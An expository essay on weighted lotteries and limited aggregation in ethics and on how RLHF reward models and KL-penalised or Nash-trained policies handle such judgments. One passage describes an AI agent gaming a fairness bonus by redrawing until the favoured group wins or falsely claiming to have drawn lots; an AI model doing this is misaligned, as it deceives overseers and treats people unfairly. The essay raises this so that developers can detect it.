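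Lotteries are harder to design when people belong to more than one group. Vong (*Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, 2020) proposes a procedure that divides each person's share of the chances among her groups. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (*Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, 2024) discuss Vong's case of a thousand people, where a rescuer can save the first 500, the last 500 or any two people. If the rescuer keeps drawing names under Timmermann's lottery, she has slightly less than a 50% chance of saving 500 people, which Vong finds deeply implausible. Vong's procedure raises the chance to 67%, but it gives only a 25% chance if the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two. Tank and colleagues conclude that people who favour weighted lotteries should treat saving more lives as a matter of degree, rather than insist that the largest groups be the most likely to win.

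### Why expected scores never favour a lottery

If a policy saves David with probability $p$ and the five otherwise, its expected score is

$$p\,r(\text{David}) + (1-p)\,r(\text{five}).$$

A lottery's expected score is a weighted average of the two rescues' scores, so it can't exceed the higher one. If each rescue scores one point per life saved, always choosing the five scores 5, a proportional lottery 4.33 and a coin toss 3. If the two rescues have equal scores, changing the odds doesn't change the expected score, so a coin toss does no better than always choosing David. With a KL penalty, equal scores leave the policy's probabilities for the two rescues unchanged, so if the starting model recommended the five 95% of the time, the trained policy will too.

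The same problem arose in economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Peter Diamond's 1967 objection can be illustrated with one kidney and two equally needy patients. Giving the kidney to either patient produces the same welfare, so on Harsanyi's view tossing a coin is just as good as choosing one of them outright. Diamond thought the toss was strictly better because it gives both patients a fair chance. This preference violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

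The usual reply is that the outcomes are under-described. "The first patient gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "the first patient gets the kidney because the doctor picked her", and it can have a higher score. The coin toss then has a higher expected score than the doctor's choice, without violating any axiom. Critics object that the axioms rule nothing out if people may redescribe outcomes whenever an axiom causes trouble. A defender can answer that a new description must add something that matters morally, such as whether someone was treated unfairly.

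This reply requires a judgment about how much fairness is worth. Suppose each life saved scores 1 and a fair draw adds a bonus, whoever wins. With David and the five, a proportional lottery scores higher than choosing the five if the bonus is more than 2/3 of a life. A coin toss needs a bonus of more than two lives, which Broome thinks is too much. A bonus of one life is enough to favour the proportional lottery over saving the larger group, however large that group is. No fixed bonus is enough to favour the coin toss for every group size. With a bonus of ten lives, for example, choosing the larger group scores higher once it has more than 21 members.

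If an AI agent carries out the rescue, the score must also depend on how the agent chose whom to save, because the outcome can be the same, with David alive and five others dead, whether the agent drew lots or favoured him.

### How the Bradley–Terry model can produce a lottery

Suppose now that each rescue's score is the logarithm of the number of people it saves. David then scores $\log 1 = 0$ and the five score $\log 5$, about 1.61. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that an annotator will prefer saving the five with probability

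$$\frac{e^{\log 5}}{e^{\log 5} + e^{\log 1}} = \frac{5}{5+1} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

This is exactly the chance that a proportional lottery gives the five. The same holds for groups of any size, because $m$ people against $n$ others get a chance of $m/(m+n)$.

The formula is a forecast of what annotators will choose, however, and not an instruction to draw lots. A policy that simply maximises the score always saves the five. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy's odds in favour of the five are $5^{1/\beta}$ to 1:

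| KL weight $\beta$ | Odds for the five | Chance of saving David |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Close to 1 to 1 | Close to 50% |
| 2 | 2.2 to 1 | 31% |
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 25 to 1 | 4% |
| 0.1 | $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625 to 1 | About one in ten million |

Depending on the training setting $\beta$, the same scores can produce something close to Taurek's coin toss, an exact proportional lottery or a near-certain rescue of the larger group. Developers can't set $\beta$ for this case alone, because it applies to every prompt. Setting it to 1 would give David a fair chance, but it would also make the policy answer an arithmetic question wrongly about as often as annotators preferred a wrong answer.

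The match also requires a starting model that recommends the five and David equally often. If the starting model recommends the five 90% of the time, a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ does so 98% of the time. If the starting model recommends David 90% of the time, the trained policy recommends the five only 36% of the time.

The match also fails when groups overlap. Vong's case with a thousand people has two groups of 500 and 499,500 possible pairs. If each rescue's score is the logarithm of its size, $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model treats all the options equally, the policy saves 500 people only one time in a thousand. Each person belongs to 999 pairs but only one large group, so the pairs have a combined weight of 999,000 and the two large groups only 1,000. Timmermann's and Vong's lotteries both avoid this by giving each person a single share, however many groups she belongs to.

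### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how training on divided preferences produces a one-sided policy. The KL penalty limits this, but it also carries over the starting model's biases. When the starting model strongly favours one response, the trained policy can end up almost never producing the other, even if the reward model represents annotators' preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

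The researchers found the conditions for this bias in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled two responses to each prompt and compared how likely the model was to produce each. The starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason, because a language model multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, which usually makes a longer response far less probable than a shorter one. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Replacing the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the starting model doesn't remove it either.

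Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over more responses. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. With logarithmic scores and one response for each rescue, it saves the five with probability 5/6, whatever the starting model recommended. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only bonus that makes the policy match the reward model in this way.

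In practice, the plain version made OPT-1.3B produce text that no longer read like human writing. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, was about 2,340, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. The researchers fixed this by giving the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model.

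The revised method reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by about 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). A perfect match would score 0, and a policy that always saved the five when the reward model implied a 5/6 chance of saving them would score only 0.18. The revised method is therefore better than ordinary training but still far from producing an accurate lottery. It also lengthened Llama's responses from 108 to 254 tokens.

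Even a perfect match would apply to individual responses, not to the recommendations they contain. If the policy can phrase "save the five" in twice as many equally good ways as "save David", the odds of it recommending the five over David rise from 5:1 to 10:1.

Calandriello and colleagues describe identity preference optimisation, another way to keep a policy from becoming one-sided. It replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the probability that annotators prefer a response to an alternative drawn from the data. If five-sixths of annotators prefer saving the five and the data contain both answers equally often, these probabilities are 2/3 for the five and 1/3 for David. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and an even starting model, the trained policy then favours the five by 28 to 1, compared with nearly ten million to one under ordinary training. A developer who wanted a proportional lottery,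 with odds of 5 to 1, would still have to tune the weight to about 0.21.

All these methods preserve a split among annotators, but different moral views can produce the same split. Someone who believes in proportional lotteries, but has to choose between "save David" and "save the five", could roll a die and choose David only on a one. If all the annotators did this, the fitted gap would be $\log 5$, and a matched policy would hold the lottery they believe in. The gap and the policy would be the same if five-sixths of the annotators were sure that the rescuer must save the five and the rest were sure that she must save David, even though none of them would want a lottery.

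### Scoring the procedure instead of the winner

Developers can avoid the problem with averages by treating the lottery as a separate response. Suppose an AI system can answer "give David the drug", "give the five the drug" or "draw one of the six names, and save that person and anyone you can save with them". A reward model can score these responses 0, 1 and 2. As with advice about a risky rescue, the third score doesn't have to be an average of the other two. A policy that maximises this score always recommends the lottery, and the only random step is drawing the name.

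Annotators can teach a reward model this preference only if the responses they compare include a lottery. Developers usually sample those responses from the model they are training, and if none of its outputs suggests a lottery, those comparisons won't include one. The responses also need to state the chances. An annotator who prefers "hold a lottery" to "save the five" may have in mind either a coin toss or a proportional lottery, which give David very different chances. Comparing the two directly would show which she prefers.

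Annotators may also score the result of a lottery instead of the procedure if they know who won. For example, they may mark down a transcript in which the agent drew David's name because five people died. An agent trained on these labels would again compare average scores. Annotators should therefore judge the procedure before they learn who won, or the scoring rule should give the same score whoever wins.

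An agent can also easily fake a fair lottery. If it earns a bonus for drawing lots and a point for each life saved, it can earn the most by redrawing until one of the five wins. It could also always save the five and falsely claim to have drawn lots. An honest proportional lottery picks the five most of the time, so an observer who saw only the results would have to see the five win 17 times in a row before the chance of an honest lottery producing that run fell below 5%. A developer who wants real lotteries has to inspect the record of the draw and give the bonus only if the agent drew once and followed the result.

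### Where the randomness comes from

An AI system could hold the lottery by choosing a name itself. A language model picks each token at random according to probabilities it learned in training, but these needn't be equal for the six names. Vong (2017), in *Measuring a Neglected Type of Lottery Unfairness*, argues that someone who should have had a 50% chance but gets only 40% is treated unfairly. A model that gives familiar names slightly higher probabilities would treat everyone else in the draw unfairly in the same way.

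The chances would also change with the system's settings. Developers and users can often adjust the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. If the choice comes down to a single token and the odds are 5 to 1 for the five at a temperature of 1, they are 25 to 1 at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so David has no chance. Further training can also shift the odds whenever the score depends on who wins.

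An outside random number generator avoids these problems, because training the policy doesn't change the generator's output. The policy only has to call the generator, list the right people and follow the result. But a user who dislikes the result can still ask for a new response. According to Broome, someone who has won a draw can justifiably complain if a later draw for the same benefit ignores her win. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (2023) defends this objection against Vong, who denies that the winner has such a complaint. If Broome is right, the system needs a lasting record of the first draw.

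### Lotteries for jobs, benefits and medicine

The same issues arise when software scores applicants for jobs or patients for treatment and an organisation takes those with the highest scores. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that this is often unfair. They draw two requirements from Broome's account: people with stronger claims should have better chances, and stronger claims should not completely override weaker ones. Always choosing the top scorers fails the second requirement because everyone below the cutoff has no chance.

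Their other argument for a lottery is that the scores are uncertain. A model may underrate someone because its training data contained few people like her. If many employers use the same software, its mistake may lead all of them to reject her. A lottery makes it less likely that the same people lose every time.

The philosopher Brad Hooker argues, against Broome, that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, it would be terrible if the second patient won. Jain and colleagues respond by proposing a partial lottery. An organisation with a hundred places could give fifty to the people with the strongest claims and allocate the other fifty by a weighted lottery among the next hundred people.

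They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, using a model that predicted who would stay out of work for at least a year. When they gave assistance to the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those chosen did stay unemployed that long. Allocating half the places by lottery lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points. In a simulation with several decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered the expected benefit by about 2%, and the share of people rejected by every decision-maker fell by more than 20%.

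Jain and colleagues don't want lotteries for every decision. A criminal court, for example, has to judge each defendant on the evidence, not against other defendants. They also argue that human inconsistency doesn't already provide enough randomness, because human biases often concentrate bad decisions on the same groups. Their argument concerns individuals who compete for places, so it supports giving David some chance but doesn't settle whether the five may pool their chances.

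In these proposals a score sets someone's chances, and nobody maximises it. A developer could use a reward model the same way by having it score the strength of each claim and letting a separate program draw the winner. The rule that turns scores into chances then matters a great deal. Many research funders, for example, now fund the best proposals, reject the worst and hold an equal lottery for those in between. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, used real review data to show that changing one reviewer's score by one point can change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing designs. They propose a rule under which the chance rises steadily with the score between a lower and an upper limit. In their tests, this rule chose better candidates than softmax sampling did at the same degree of stability. Softmax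 sampling, like preference matching, makes chances proportional to the exponential of the score.

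## What happens when small harms count only some of the time?

In the lotteries for David and the five, everyone has an equally strong claim to the drug. Limited aggregation also covers claims of different strengths. As the argument from a death to a headache by small steps suggested, its verdicts on pairs of options can form a cycle, which fixed scores cannot represent. A reward model may still be able to represent the view, depending on which version the annotators hold and whether the model's input includes every available option.

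### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The best-known version is a rule that Voorhoeve calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out its five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
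4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The right option is the one that satisfies relevant claims with the greatest total strength.

The fourth clause needs a threshold. In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer uses Voorhoeve's method of finding it, which is to ask what a person may prefer when her own interests are at stake. Someone may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache is not relevant, because she may not let a stranger die to avoid one. A person with a headache therefore has no complaint against a rescuer who ignores it to save a life, since she may not put her own headache first herself.

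A score with a ceiling gives some weight to every claim, including those that a relevance view would give none. Steuwer objects that with a ceiling, saving one more person from a severe disability eventually matters less than curing one headache. On the curves described earlier, where each harm has its own ceiling, sparing an eleventh person a severe disability adds less than a thousandth of a point, while sparing the first person a headache adds half a point. Relevance views avoid this because every claim that counts keeps its full strength.

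### Three rescues in a circle

Suppose a claim is relevant when it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim it competes with. A rescue service has one crew and three options:

| Option | Whom it helps | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One person who will otherwise die | 100 | 100 |
| B | Ten people who each face a serious injury | 30 | 300 |
| C | A hundred people who each face a broken finger | 9 | 900 |

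If only A and B are available, the injuries count, because 30 is more than a quarter of 100, and B wins by 300 to 100. If only B and C are available, the broken fingers count, because 9 is more than a quarter of 30, and C wins by 900 to 300. But if only A and C are available, the broken fingers don't count, because 9 is less than a quarter of 100, and A wins by 100 to 0. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so no fixed scores fit all three verdicts.

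When all three options are available, the rule ignores the fingers because they compete with the claim of 100, and it picks B. If A becomes unavailable, the rule switches to C, even though it had already rejected A. The ranking of B and C therefore depends on whether A is available. This appears to violate contraction consistency, a standard condition of rational choice under which removing an unchosen option should not change the choice.

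Voorhoeve replies that changing which options are available changes the options themselves. Helping people with broken fingers when someone is dying is morally different from helping them when nobody is. Tomlin finds this kind of reply convincing and shows that even a utilitarian may need it. Suppose a utilitarian must give a prize to Ann, Bob or Cy. Everyone else would be happiest if Ann won, then Bob, then Cy, but Cy would be miserable if he lost to Ann. Choosing between two candidates at a time, the utilitarian should choose Ann over Bob, Bob over Cy, and Cy over Ann. She can avoid this cycle by treating "Ann wins and Cy is miserable" as a different option from "Ann wins", and Voorhoeve can say the same about a rescue that ignores a dying person.

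Cyclic choices can also be costly. Suppose the service has prepared for A and can pay a small fee to switch to B, another to switch to C, and a third to switch back to A. If it always pays to move to the better of the two options, it pays three times and ends where it began, which philosophers call a money pump. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's theory faces two problems because it requires cyclic choices, and that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve them fails. Privitera adds that if morality can require people to pay something to do the right thing, the theory will sometimes require them to bear unnecessary costs. A service that foresees all three offers could refuse the first, but the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has argued that even an agent with foresight can fall into a money pump.

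### When the model can see every option

Voorhoeve's rule is easier to score than the cycle suggests. The total strength of an option's relevant claims is a single number, and it depends only on the option and the menu:

| Available options | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 300 | | B |
| B and C | | 300 | 900 | C |
| A and C | 100 | | 0 | A |
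| A, B and C | 100 | 300 | 0 | B |

If every prompt listed all the options, a reward model could in principle learn these scores and follow Voorhoeve's rule exactly, but many real prompts don't list them. A mayor who asks how to spend a budget surplus could spend it on almost anything, including saving somebody's life, and it is unclear whether that possibility makes every smaller claim irrelevant.

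Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, thinks Voorhoeve is wrong to decide once, for the whole menu, whether a claim counts. One of her counterexamples can be given with the numbers used here. Suppose B helps eleven people with serious injuries, and C helps ten other people with serious injuries and the hundred with broken fingers. C beats A on the serious injuries alone, by 300 to 100. It beats B by 1,200 to 330, because broken fingers count when weighed against serious injuries. But when all three options are available, the dying person's claim makes the fingers irrelevant, and Voorhoeve's rule picks B by 330 to 300. Mann finds this hard to accept because A is already ruled out, so the fingers should help to decide between B and C. Voorhoeve could answer that respect for the dying person requires ignoring the fingers altogether, but Mann thinks it only requires not counting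 them against that person's claim.

This second example has no cycle. A single set of scores fits all the pairwise verdicts, with C at the top. A reward model trained on prompts with two options could therefore predict every label correctly and still depart from Voorhoeve's rule when a prompt includes all three.

Another problem is that the strength of a person's claim can depend on the menu of options. Suppose one option saves a stranger's life and leaves a million people with headaches, another cures the headaches and lets the stranger die, and a third lets everyone die. If we measure each person's claim against the worst that could happen to her, each of the million has a claim of strength 100 to be saved from death and cured of her headache, and 99 to be saved with the headache. All these claims are relevant, so the rule adds up the million differences of 1 and favours letting the stranger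 die. Mann tries two other ways of measuring claims across a whole menu and finds a counterexample to each. Comparing two options at a time avoids the problem, because each person then has only two possible levels of well-being. In a doctoral thesis, Mann (2026) again concludes that the view gives plausible guidance in larger menus only if its moral reasons favour one option over another specific option, rather than favouring an option overall.

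### Choosing from a cycle

On this account, Mann has to explain what to do when every option loses to another. She compares the problem to a boxing championship in which three boxers have each won one fight and lost one. If one lost by a knockout and the other two lost on points, the knockout seems to count against that boxer more than the points losses count against the other two.

Mann's rule therefore picks the option that can best be justified to the people who would have benefited from the option that beats it. If the service picks A, it can tell the people in B that it saved a life (weight 100). If it picks B, it can tell the people in C that it prevented ten serious injuries (weight 300). If it picks C, it can say nothing to the dying person, because the fingers don't count against her claim. B has the strongest justification, so the service should pick B. When several options beat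 the same one, Mann uses the weakest of the beaten option's justifications. She applies the rule only when every option is beaten, and she first sets aside options outside the leading cycle.

The seemingly simpler rule of choosing the option that loses by the smallest margin favours the broken fingers, because A loses to B by 200, B loses to C by 600, and C loses to A by only 100. Mann rejects this rule because she considers C's defeat by A the worst of the three, even though it is the narrowest.

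Brown (2020), in *Is close enough good enough?*, surveys several formal versions of limited aggregation. One is to choose an option that no other option beats, which gives no answer in a cycle. Brown instead proposes following chains of comparisons. Because B is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as C, B also counts as at least as good as C when choosing from this menu. The same reasoning works from any starting point, so all three options are permissible. This version always permits at least one option. It also satisfies expansion consistency, under which, if an option is permissible, so is any option on the menu that is at least as good in a direct comparison.

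Three equal scores would express Brown's verdict on the whole menu, but not his verdicts on the pairs. Mann objects that the verdict on the whole menu is wrong, because letting someone die to prevent broken fingers seems just as wrong whether or not B is available.

### Groups with mixed claims

In the examples with a cycle, everyone in a group has the same claim. Tomlin argues that limited aggregation has a worse problem when a group contains people with different claims, because the fourth clause can then be read in two ways.

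On the reading he calls Anchor by Competition, each claim is measured against the strongest claim on the other side. Suppose a hundred people with broken fingers join each side of the choice between A and B. Those on A's side count because they compete with serious injuries, so A's total rises to 1,000. B's total stays at 300, because the broken fingers on its side compete with a death and don't count. Adding the same claims to both sides has changed the choice from B to A. A would still win even if two hundred people joined B and only a hundred joined A.

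On the other reading, Anchor by Strength, each claim is measured against the strongest claim on either side, including its own side. Without the dying person, C beats B by 900 to 300. If she joins C, her claim makes the finger claims in that group irrelevant, so C's total falls to 100 and it loses to B.

The philosopher Joe Horton developed these problems into a dilemma in 2018. Hart explains it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* using hospital wards and four levels of harm: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two claims at any level balance one claim at the level above, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels higher. So four lost limbs balance a death, but no number of lost fingers can.

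Suppose Ward A contains one dying man and Ward B contains a thousand people who will each lose a finger. The hospital should treat Ward A. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia join Ward A, and five people facing the loss of a limb join Ward B. On versions of limited aggregation that match claims one after another, the five lost limbs outweigh the man's death. The thousand lost fingers then outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia, since four hundred lost fingers would be enough to balance them. These versions therefore imply that the hospital should now treat Ward B, even though Ward A gained more and stronger claims than Ward B did. Hart agrees with Horton that this result, the dilemma's first horn, is devastating, but points out that a view can avoid it by continuing to favour Ward A.

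The second horn of the dilemma applies to views that count small harms only some of the time, known as limited aggregation. In separate choices, saving five limbs beats saving one man's life, and saving a thousand fingers beats preventing a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if the hospital merges the two winning groups into one ward and the two losing groups into another, the ward with the losing groups wins. Hart shows that no version of limited aggregation can avoid this kind of reversal. Pairing the same four groups differently reverses the winners, because saving the man's life beats saving the fingers and preventing paraplegia beats saving the limbs. Any verdict on the merged wards therefore contradicts the verdicts from one of the two pairings.

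Hart thinks limited aggregation is defensible despite this. A DVD is worth less to someone who already owns the film on Blu-ray, and a football team with the better player in every position can lose to a team that plays well together. Similarly, the dying man's presence changes which other claims count. Hart treats the principle that winners combine into winners as a default, so each exception needs an explanation.

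This creates a problem for an AI agent that earns a fixed score for each decision and maximises the total. If one option scores higher in the first decision and another scores higher in the second, their total is always higher than that of the two rejected options. The agent therefore satisfies the principle, which limited aggregation must violate. As with the power network, developers could avoid this by scoring the whole set of decisions together.

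Several philosophers have tried to repair the rule for mixed groups. In a doctoral thesis, van Gils proposes a more precise version, Sequential Claims-Matching, and discusses how to match claims and what to do with partial leftovers. According to Hart, one matching rule that van Gils and Tomlin describe falls on the first horn. Steuwer proposes balancing claims against each other, starting with the strongest, and allowing only relevant claims to balance. He also lets anyone with a strong claim veto all claims that are irrelevant to hers if counting them would leave her without help. In Hart's wards, the dying man could veto the finger claims, and Ward A would win. Steuwer thinks his view answers all the recent objections, but Hart argues that it still falls on a version of the first horn.

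Annotators who all accept limited aggregation may therefore give conflicting labels on mixed groups, and most real choices involve mixed groups.

### What the Bradley–Terry model does with the cycle

Suppose every annotator follows the rule in the original cycle, where each group has uniform claims, and the network gives each rescue one fixed score, whatever the prompt or the alternatives. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores. The score differences A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to zero, so widening one to fit its labels better makes another pair fit worse. The model therefore predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, even though the annotators were unanimous.

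This tie is fragile. Suppose developers compare A with C ten times less often than they compare the other pairs. That could easily happen if most of their prompts set harms of similar severity against each other. By symmetry, B's score exceeds A's by the same amount $g$ as C's exceeds B's, and the best fit maximises

$$2\log\sigma(g) + 0.1\,\log\sigma(-2g).$$

Setting the derivative to zero and writing $u = e^g$ gives $u^3 - 9u^2 - 10 = 0$, so $u$ is about 9.12 and $g$ about 2.2. C ends up about 4.4 above A. The model predicts that 99% of annotators will prefer preventing the broken fingers to saving the life, although every label on that pair goes the other way. Other frequencies give other rankings:

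| How often developers compare A with C, relative to each other pair | Predicted preference for B over A | Predicted preference for C over A |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 90% | 99% |
| Half as often | 63% | 74% |
| Equally often | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as often | 40% | 30% |

C does well in the first row because it is seldom compared with A, the one option that beats it. Comparing A with C more often protects the dying person by making the model rank A above C, but the model then also ranks A above B, which contradicts every label on that pair.

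If developers never compare A with C, the labels don't limit how far C's score can rise above A's, and only regularisation or early stopping does. Even with a gap of 4.4, a policy trained with a weak KL penalty almost never recommends saving the life when the alternative is C.

### How to test whether any score fits

Developers can check for this problem before they train anything. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of preference probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. For three options, the condition is

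$$\log\frac{P(B \succ A)}{P(A \succ B)} + \log\frac{P(C \succ B)}{P(B \succ C)} + \log\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = 0.$$

If scores exist, the three terms are $r(B)-r(A)$, $r(C)-r(B)$ and $r(A)-r(C)$, which add up to zero. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, we can give any one option a score of 0 and find each other score by adding log odds along a path of comparisons from that option, because all paths between the same two options give the same total.

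Suppose 75% of annotators prefer B to A and 75% prefer C to B. Each of these preferences has log odds of about 1.1. Scores can fit all three comparisons only if the log odds sum to zero, so the log odds of preferring A to C must be about −2.2, which means 10% of annotators prefer A to C. If 75% prefer A to C, the sum is about 3.3 and no scores fit. The test works only when every probability is strictly between 0 and 1, because unanimous labels have infinite log odds. Developers also have to allow for sampling noise.

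The sum can differ from zero even when the majorities form no cycle, and the fitted ranking can then be wrong. In an example from Xing, about 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z and 88% prefer Y to Z. A majority prefers X to each alternative, but the best-fitting scores rank Y first because Y's large margin over Z raises its score.

A failed test doesn't show that annotators believe in limited aggregation. Xing models an annotator's log odds of choosing one answer over another as the real difference in value, multiplied by how attentive she is, plus a default pull towards one answer. The pull might come from the order of the answers or from a striking word. Annotators who add up all harms should prefer C to B and B to A. But if the word "death" pulls them strongly towards A when the alternative is a broken finger, they can produce the same cycle as Voorhoeve's followers. Xing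 proves that for any underlying scores, some pattern of defaults reproduces the observed preferences exactly, so more labels of the same kind can't distinguish the explanations. Xing also found cycles that sampling noise doesn't explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, so developers should expect some failures unrelated to morality.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit the real preferences, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to them, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each pair's error is weighted by how often developers compare that pair, which is why the ranking of A and C depends on the sampling.

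Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting preference data that guarantees a reward model can fit them. Developers draw the winning responses from one source and, independently, the losing ones from another, for instance by having one model write good answers and another write bad ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second does. Such data can never contain a cycle, so they would pass Xing's test even if everyone the system serves accepted limited aggregation.

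### Scoring pairs instead of responses

A general preference model gives up the assumption that each response has one score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, explain that it gives each response a list of numbers, or vector, $v$, and calculates the log odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ as

$$s(y, y') = v_y^{\top} W\, v_{y'}, \qquad W^{\top} = -W.$$

The second equation makes the matrix $W$ skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses changes only the sign. If 80% of annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, the model automatically predicts that 20% prefer $y'$ to $y$.

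Two numbers per response are enough to represent the three rescues. With vectors of length 1, each rescue is a point on a circle, and the formula becomes a constant $k$ times the sine of the angle from one point to the other. If B is at 0°, A at 120° and C at 240°, each rescue lies 120° before the one it beats. The sine of 120° is about 0.87, so with $k = 4$ each winner gets log odds of about 3.5, or a 97% chance of being preferred. A larger $k$ brings that chance closer to 100%.

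But if a larger crew could help everyone in A, B and C, that option should beat all three. On the circle, a point beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and A, B and C never all lie in the same half. Two numbers are therefore too few to represent both the cycle and an option that beats everything in it. Huang and colleagues show that longer vectors solve this for some cycles, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle for which no such option can exist.

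They therefore use a hybrid model that adds an ordinary difference in scores to the skew-symmetric product, so that helping everyone can have a very high score. Under certain assumptions, any pattern of preferences splits in exactly one way into a part that scores can express and a purely cyclic part. For the evenly balanced cycle of rescues, the part that scores can express is zero, which matches the Bradley–Terry fit. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the hybrid version of a small Gemma model scored 1.23% higher than the alternatives. This gain is modest, but the benchmark covers ordinary requests rather than cases designed to distinguish between moral views.

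### Training against a rival policy

A model of pairs can say that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, but a policy still has to recommend something. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the choice as a game between two policies. As Huang and colleagues describe it, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best against its toughest rival $\pi'$:

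$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

With the three rescues, this game is rock-paper-scissors. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the policy recommends A, B and C. If the rival always recommends C, the policy wins when it recommends A and loses when it recommends B, so it needs $a \geq b$ to win at least half the time. A rival that always recommends A requires $b \geq c$, and one that always recommends B requires $c \geq a$. Together, these conditions imply $a = b = c$, so the policy must recommend each rescue a third of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry ranking, this result doesn't depend on how often developers compare each pair, as long as they learn the preferences accurately.

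Voorhoeve and Mann would both reject this policy because they think the service must choose B. The policy chooses something else two-thirds of the time, and in half of those cases it prevents broken fingers and lets someone die. Brown's rule permits all three rescues, so no single recommendation would be wrong on that view. But the rule doesn't call for a random choice, and fairness doesn't justify this lottery either. C gets a one-third chance because it beats B, not because the people with broken fingers have a claim to that chance.

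Disagreement among annotators can make the policy somewhat better. If 95% prefer A to C, while only 70% prefer B to A and 70% prefer C to B, the policy picks B about 53% of the time and A and C about 24% each. Each rescue's probability is proportional to the margin by which annotators prefer one of the other two rescues to the other. The more annotators agree that a life outweighs broken fingers, the more often the policy picks B, which fits Mann's idea that C's defeat is the most serious. But even if they all agree, C keeps some probability as long as majorities prefer C to B and B to A.

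The cycle disappears if annotators apply Voorhoeve's rule to the full menu. B then beats both A and C, and the Nash policy always recommends it. An ordinary reward model could learn from the same labels to rank B first, so Nash learning adds nothing in that case.

### What comparisons of two options leave out

Suppose a prompt lists all three rescues, and an annotator compares a response that recommends B with one that recommends C. She may choose C, because it beats B in a direct comparison, or B, because it is the best of the three. Each label correctly answers a reasonable question, but a data set that mixes them will show a split that doesn't reflect any moral disagreement. Developers can avoid this only by telling annotators whether to take the other options into account.

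Labels from prompts with just two options have a different limitation. People can agree on every pair and still disagree about the whole menu. The last column in this table uses Mann's example, in which C also prevents ten serious injuries:

| Rule | Choice from the original A, B and C | Choice when C also prevents ten injuries and B prevents eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Voorhoeve | B | B |
| Mann | B | C |
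| Brown | Any of the three | C |
| Narrowest defeat | C | C |

Pairwise labels could not show which of these rules an annotator follows, however many were collected. A label records that C lost to A, but not whether the broken fingers were outweighed or didn't count at all, and Mann's rule depends on that difference. Asking annotators how much better the winner is might not help, because if they answered with the difference in relevant claims, C would appear to lose by the smallest margin.

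Developers could instead ask annotators to choose from three or more options and keep the full list in the prompt. This takes many more labels, since twenty options form 190 pairs but 1,140 sets of three. If developers later split each choice into pairs without keeping the list with every pair, "B is better than C" looks like a judgment about those two rescues alone, and it contradicts the label the same annotator would give if nobody were dying.

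## What does pooling many annotators' judgments do to a minority moral view?

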